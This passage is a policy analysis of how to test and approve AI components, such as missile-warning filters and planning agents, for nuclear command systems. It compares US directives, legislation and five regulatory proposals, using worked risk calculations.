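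Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about agentic systems can come only from service, so fielding one has to be a continuing decision. They recommend monitoring the system's behaviour, remeasuring its normal performance at intervals, and watching for changes in its goals. Test evidence should have an expiry condition, and a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, approval of a classifier might lapse after six months, or as soon as an opponent tests a new missile, unless the owner produces fresh results.

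Monitoring works well for frequent errors. If a classifier normally shows the officer ten harmless scenes a day and the number rises to 20, engineers will notice within days. But if the rate of convincing false attacks doubles from one in 100 years to one in 50, a year of monitoring has a 98 per cent chance of showing nothing. Engineers also learn little from peacetime monitoring about how the system will behave in a crisis. Use in a crisis is the last and most dangerous stage of fielding, and it may begin without warning.

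In most industries, failures eventually supply the missing evidence. Civil aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines corrected what they found. The same process fixed the Patriot's clock, but the fix reached Dhahran one day after the failure had killed soldiers there. Learning from failures is a poor way to improve a system whose first serious failure might start a nuclear war, because there may be no chance to correct it afterwards.

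Near misses are the best substitute, but armed forces have often kept them secret or failed to record them. The alarm of September 1983 became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, so American engineers could not have used it at the time to check their own satellites and procedures. If a learned system only slightly exaggerates a threat, people may not recognise the near miss.

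## What must be shown before fielding, and what more should be required?

American rules for deciding whether a system is ready for service are fairly detailed for weapons that choose their own targets, but much less so for software that warns or advises.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must pass hardware and software checks, then realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and stay within the time and area its commander intended.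 They must also show that the weapon is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

The directive's original 2012 version required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" arising from complex operating conditions. Testers cannot plan a test for a behaviour they have not anticipated, but they can choose methods that tend to expose such behaviour, such as the automated search that found the circular agreement among three aircraft. The directive does not prescribe a method or define how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the Pentagon's head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

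An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. If its algorithms, its mission or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially, it has to be reviewed again. The condition about countermeasures matters because Parnas's main worry about missile defence was that an enemy could invalidate the software's assumptions without changing the software. But several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The Patriot and Aegis seem to fit that description. They would still need testing, but both have shot down aircraft that were not attacking anyone.

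### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon, such as a missile-warning classifier or a planning agent that writes options for a commander. The classifier and the planning agent still fall under the Pentagon's ordinary rules for testing what it buys, but the Pentagon's guidebook on AI is only advice to their developers. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

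Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on policy rather than engineering. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but operators reportedly still decide whether to attack. If a commander relaxed the policy that leaves this decision to operators during a war, the drones would be under much less human control while running exactly the same software that the testers approved.

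The same article notes that nobody knows where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall in the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring strike-planning agents under the directive. Missile warning might still fall outside it, because a warning sensor does not choose targets.

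The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No update seems to be public yet. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days and called for plans for an AI test range.

The memorandum also requires contracts to prevent a company from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers, because a model should then not change secretly after its tests. But it also calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and frequent changes would make old test results obsolete even if the government approved them.

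### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge the tests of weapons the services wanted to buy. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the testing was rigorous and realistic. It also sets standards for the data that programmes must collect after fielding.

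In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors, saying this would remove duplicated work. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the following year's defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

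The services run most tests themselves, so testing continues with a smaller office, but fewer outsiders can question a test plan or notice that a bad result has been played down in a summary. Sagan's history of nuclear near misses and Ding's account of the Patriot both suggest that warnings get lost when this outside scrutiny is weak. Learned components also add work, since each retrained version may need new evidence.

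The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the office more duties. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, an improvement on NORAD, which kept no record of false messages before June 1980. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from informing the person who decides.

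### Other states and the promises about human control

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), has a wider scope and covers military AI in general, including intelligence tools as well as weapons. It requires teams to assess risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. On nuclear weapons, it follows Britain's 2022 promise to maintain "human political control" of them, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. That promise doesn't cover how to test the software that informs the people in control.

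China and Russia have published principles but little about their testing. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by the nuclear-armed states. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for people to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to remain under human control. Russia also supports human control, but objects to putting terms such as "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. Its concern about definitions is reasonable, but a shared testing standard would be hard to write without such terms.

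Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

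In its May 2026 wording, the Trump administration covers an earlier stage as well, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. Yet a watch officer who reads a filter's output is in the loop even if the filter has already discarded the data showing a launch. None of these laws, statements and resolutions sets a testing standard for nuclear-adjacent systems, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed guidelines on how states may use AI in nuclear operations.

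Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is mainly interested in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some work continues on nuclear uses such as the cybersecurity of NC3. They call China's agreement with the United States a valuable first step. Their account is reassuring about launch controls but much less so about nuclear-adjacent systems, because those systems are most common in planning and intelligence.

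The debate has therefore moved from whether people should keep control to what would make their control effective. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. People who accept that aim still disagree about which safeguards to require, and the main proposals differ most on what should count as evidence.

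### Keep deep learning out

Leveson would prohibit AI in NC3, and other writers want to keep at least some kinds of AI away from the information that leaders use. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* cites the view that language models are still too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that AI will leave commanders less time for judgement and may give them a menu of responses written by an algorithm. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced a bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left that ban out of its draft.

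The best argument for excluding learned components is that officials only have to find out whether a component is learned. To permit one, they would have to judge how it will behave in an attack that has never happened, which nobody can do. Identifying learned components is much easier, although the Pentagon's weapons programmes have got even that wrong. If a mistake might start a nuclear war, it is reasonable to prefer the rule that is easier to apply.

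It is hard to decide where the excluded area ends. A failure in a warning sensor could prompt nuclear use, but so could a failure in a conventional intelligence platform or a program that tracks mobile launchers. A rule covering all of these would remove tools that US forces already use in war, while one covering only launch controls would forbid something that no nuclear state is known to be planning. Other countries also could not easily check compliance, because a learned classifier and a hand-written one may run on identical computers.

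Excluding learned components does not make the rest of the system safe, as NORAD's false alarms showed, and it would also rule out those that could prevent similar errors. The evidence against language models applies only partly to a frozen image classifier with one task.

### Set a numerical ceiling

Saltini and Pan (2024) propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that nuclear-armed states regulate the risk of accidental launch instead of the technology. The states would agree on a maximum probability, such as one in ten million per year, and apply it to any mixture of AI and older equipment.

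Saltini and Pan take the regulation of American nuclear power stations as their model. Regulators first relied on prescribed safety features, without calculating how likely each accident was. Work on estimating those probabilities began with a study in 1975 and expanded after the accident at Three Mile Island. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet but may do so by a ripcord or an automatic device. Similarly, Saltini and Pan would let a state choose its own command system as long as it could show that the risk was low enough.

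Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which lists the steps from a first error to an accident and the chance that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan suggest starting the tree with an AI system inventing threat data. The numbers in the table below are hypothetical. In the last column, the officers check the false report on a display that uses the same faulty data.

| Step | Separate data for the officers | Same data for the officers |
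|---|---|---|
| AI invents threat data | Once a year | Once a year |
| Automatic checks miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Resulting risk per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |

This one kind of error uses up the whole permitted risk even with separate data, and the risk is 50 times as high with shared data, although a person is in the loop in both cases. The tree also shows which improvement would reduce the risk most. Halving the number of invented threats would halve the risk, while giving the officers their own data would divide it by 50. Being able to compare improvements in this way is the strongest reason to use the method, even if the individual numbers are rough.

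A legal ceiling, however, needs better numbers than a comparison between designs does. Testing alone would take 30 million failure-free years to support a limit of one in ten million a year, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from the estimates in the tree. Any estimate of the chance that leaders launch because of a false report is close to guesswork. An official who wanted approval could change that estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and nobody could prove him wrong. Reactor engineers can at least collect failure records for pumps and valves, and they don't have to account for an opponent who studies those parts.

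Saltini and Pan concede that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational factors, and that reactor regulators have kept some prescribed features and layers of backup for this reason. They also accept that the calculation may be impossible, or that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high. They think the attempt would still be useful, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

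### Review the whole enterprise

A filter may pass every test while another office connects the same model to the radar data meant to check the filter. An organisation that looks at programmes one at a time could easily miss this. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) therefore proposes "fail-safe reviews" in every nuclear-armed country. These periodic, comprehensive and independent reviews would examine how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

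The United States completed such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. Williams wants new reviews that take account of AI. She argues that developers of leading models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and officials do not understand advanced AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that technology could be adequately tested, but she thinks those assumptions may no longer hold.

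This proposal fits the problem of emergence better than the others because it is the only one that starts with the connections between systems. A review could begin by listing every learned component whose output can feed into a nuclear decision, then identify which of them share data, models or suppliers.

But the reviewers would have the same imperfect methods as everyone else, so if adequate testing is impossible, an independent committee could not do it either. If reviews take place every five years and the models change every six months, the system will also change about ten times between reviews. Officials could require a smaller review after each important change, but that would require a continuing process. Much of the result would be secret, so the public would have to take the government's word that it had acted on the findings.

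### Approve narrow uses for a limited time

Richard and colleagues recommend narrow claims, expiring evidence and named owners for agentic systems, and these would supply such a process. Their best argument is that a permanent certificate would overstate what is known, and that requiring complete evidence in advance would exclude every agentic system.

An expiring approval also lapses if nobody acts, so the people who want to keep the system have to produce new evidence. If the approval were permanent, somebody who suspected a problem would have to persuade the organisation to withdraw a useful tool. Expiry is therefore a significant advantage in organisations that tend to explain away bad news.

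The arrangement works less well for a warning system. A crisis is likely to bring the changes that make the evidence expire, such as new enemy missiles or an unfamiliar pattern of activity. The commander would then have to switch off a tool the crew relies on or extend its approval without evidence, and would be more likely to extend it, especially if the crew has lost practice with the old system. Naming an owner helps if that person can refuse an extension, but does little good if they can only be blamed afterwards, since a nuclear war may leave nobody to blame them.

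### Count the cost of delay

All of these safeguards take time, and the old system stays in service meanwhile. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a nuclear crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous. He also warns that machine learning's limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

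In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, who studies security policy at Stanford, likewise sees serious risks as well as benefits, which he finds mainly in predictive maintenance and operational planning. He insists on meaningful human control and would assess the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture. On that principle, the same warning filter is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch before enemy warheads land than in one prepared to absorb an attack first.

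A calculation shows when waiting does harm. Suppose the present system gives leaders one convincing false attack in 100 years, and a new filter is expected to reduce this to one in 200. A delay of ten years then costs

10 × (1/100 − 1/200) = 0.05 false attacks.

Now suppose there is a chance q that the filter has a hidden flaw and will produce one false attack in 20 years. Its average rate is

(1 − q)/200 + q/20,

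which is worse than the present system if q is above about 11 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the filter is sound should field it, and someone who is only 85 per cent sure should wait. The case for speed is therefore legitimate, but it depends on confidence about the flaw that testers are least likely to find.

Robert Peters, of the Heritage Foundation think tank, makes a bolder case for a different use of AI, predicting how an adversary would respond to American strikes. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), which first appeared in RealClearDefense, gives an example in which the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model predicts a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, and a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear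 strike on Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several, and people would still make the decision. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it.

The argument is sound if its condition holds, but nobody knows how to establish that it does. Suppose a rival model puts the chance of a nuclear response at 2 per cent instead of 12. After ten such crises without nuclear use, the evidence would favour the rival by only about three to one, since

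0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent and 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28 per cent.

A commander may need to choose between the models before the first of those crises. Both would give exact percentages, which someone under pressure can mistake for measurements.

### A learned filter in missile warning

The five positions are easier to compare on a single case. Missile warning is a realistic choice because CSIS's *Left of Launch* lists intelligence and warning among four priority areas for AI, all well before any launch decision. Suppose the existing software shows a watch officer ten harmless infrared scenes a day, and a learned filter would remove nine of them. The filter has run silently alongside the old system for a year without discarding a real launch. It also did well on simulated mass attacks, but nobody can confirm that the simulations are realistic.

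Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because the filter is not a weapon. The filter would also be consistent with the promises of human control, because the officer, the commander and the president would all remain in place. The positions give different answers. Except for Leveson's general ban, these answers are inferred from the writers' principles, since none of them has judged this filter, and Peters does not argue for AI in missile warning at all.

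| Position | Would it allow the filter? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deep learning out | No | Hardly any test result |
| Numerical ceiling | Yes, if the risk from the whole chain stays below the limit | Better estimates of how each safeguard fails |
| Fail-safe review | Only after a review of everything connected to it | A discovery that the radars use the same model |
| Narrow, expiring approval | Yes, for a limited period and a stated kind of scene | A new missile or satellite, or a shift in the filter's behaviour |
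| Cost of delay | Yes, if it is probably better than the present system | A trial in which crews do worse with the filter |

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a trial could settle. If the officer sees ten harmless scenes a day, or 3,650 a year, and mistakes one in 100,000 of them for an attack, she will raise a false alarm about once in 27 years. With the filter she sees only 365 a year, so the interval grows to about 274 years. But if she comes to believe that anything the filter shows her must be serious, and mistakes one in 10,000, the interval falls back to 27 years.

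Testers could measure this, but not quickly. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 harmless scenes without a mistake. One hundred officers at practice desks, each seeing one scene a day, would take 300 days to get through that many. Showing each officer 300 scenes in a week would be much faster, but alarms would no longer be rare, and the officers may trust them because they are rare. A supporter of early fielding should want the slow trial, since the case for the filter depends on the result.

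Most of the positions would be closer together if the filter only ranked the scenes and hid none, since the officer could still examine those it rated harmless. A narrow approval would be easier to justify, and an event tree would gain a separate safeguard. Leveson's rule would still exclude the filter, with some reason, because a busy officer may stop opening scenes at the bottom of the list.

The two sides still disagree about who has to prove what. Supporters of exclusion want the new filter to meet a standard of assurance that nobody has tested the old system against. Those who stress the harm from delay compare the two systems on equal terms, even though the old one has decades of service and the new one has a year. A fair comparison would give the old system credit for that record, but only for peacetime, because neither system has ever had to recognise a nuclear attack.
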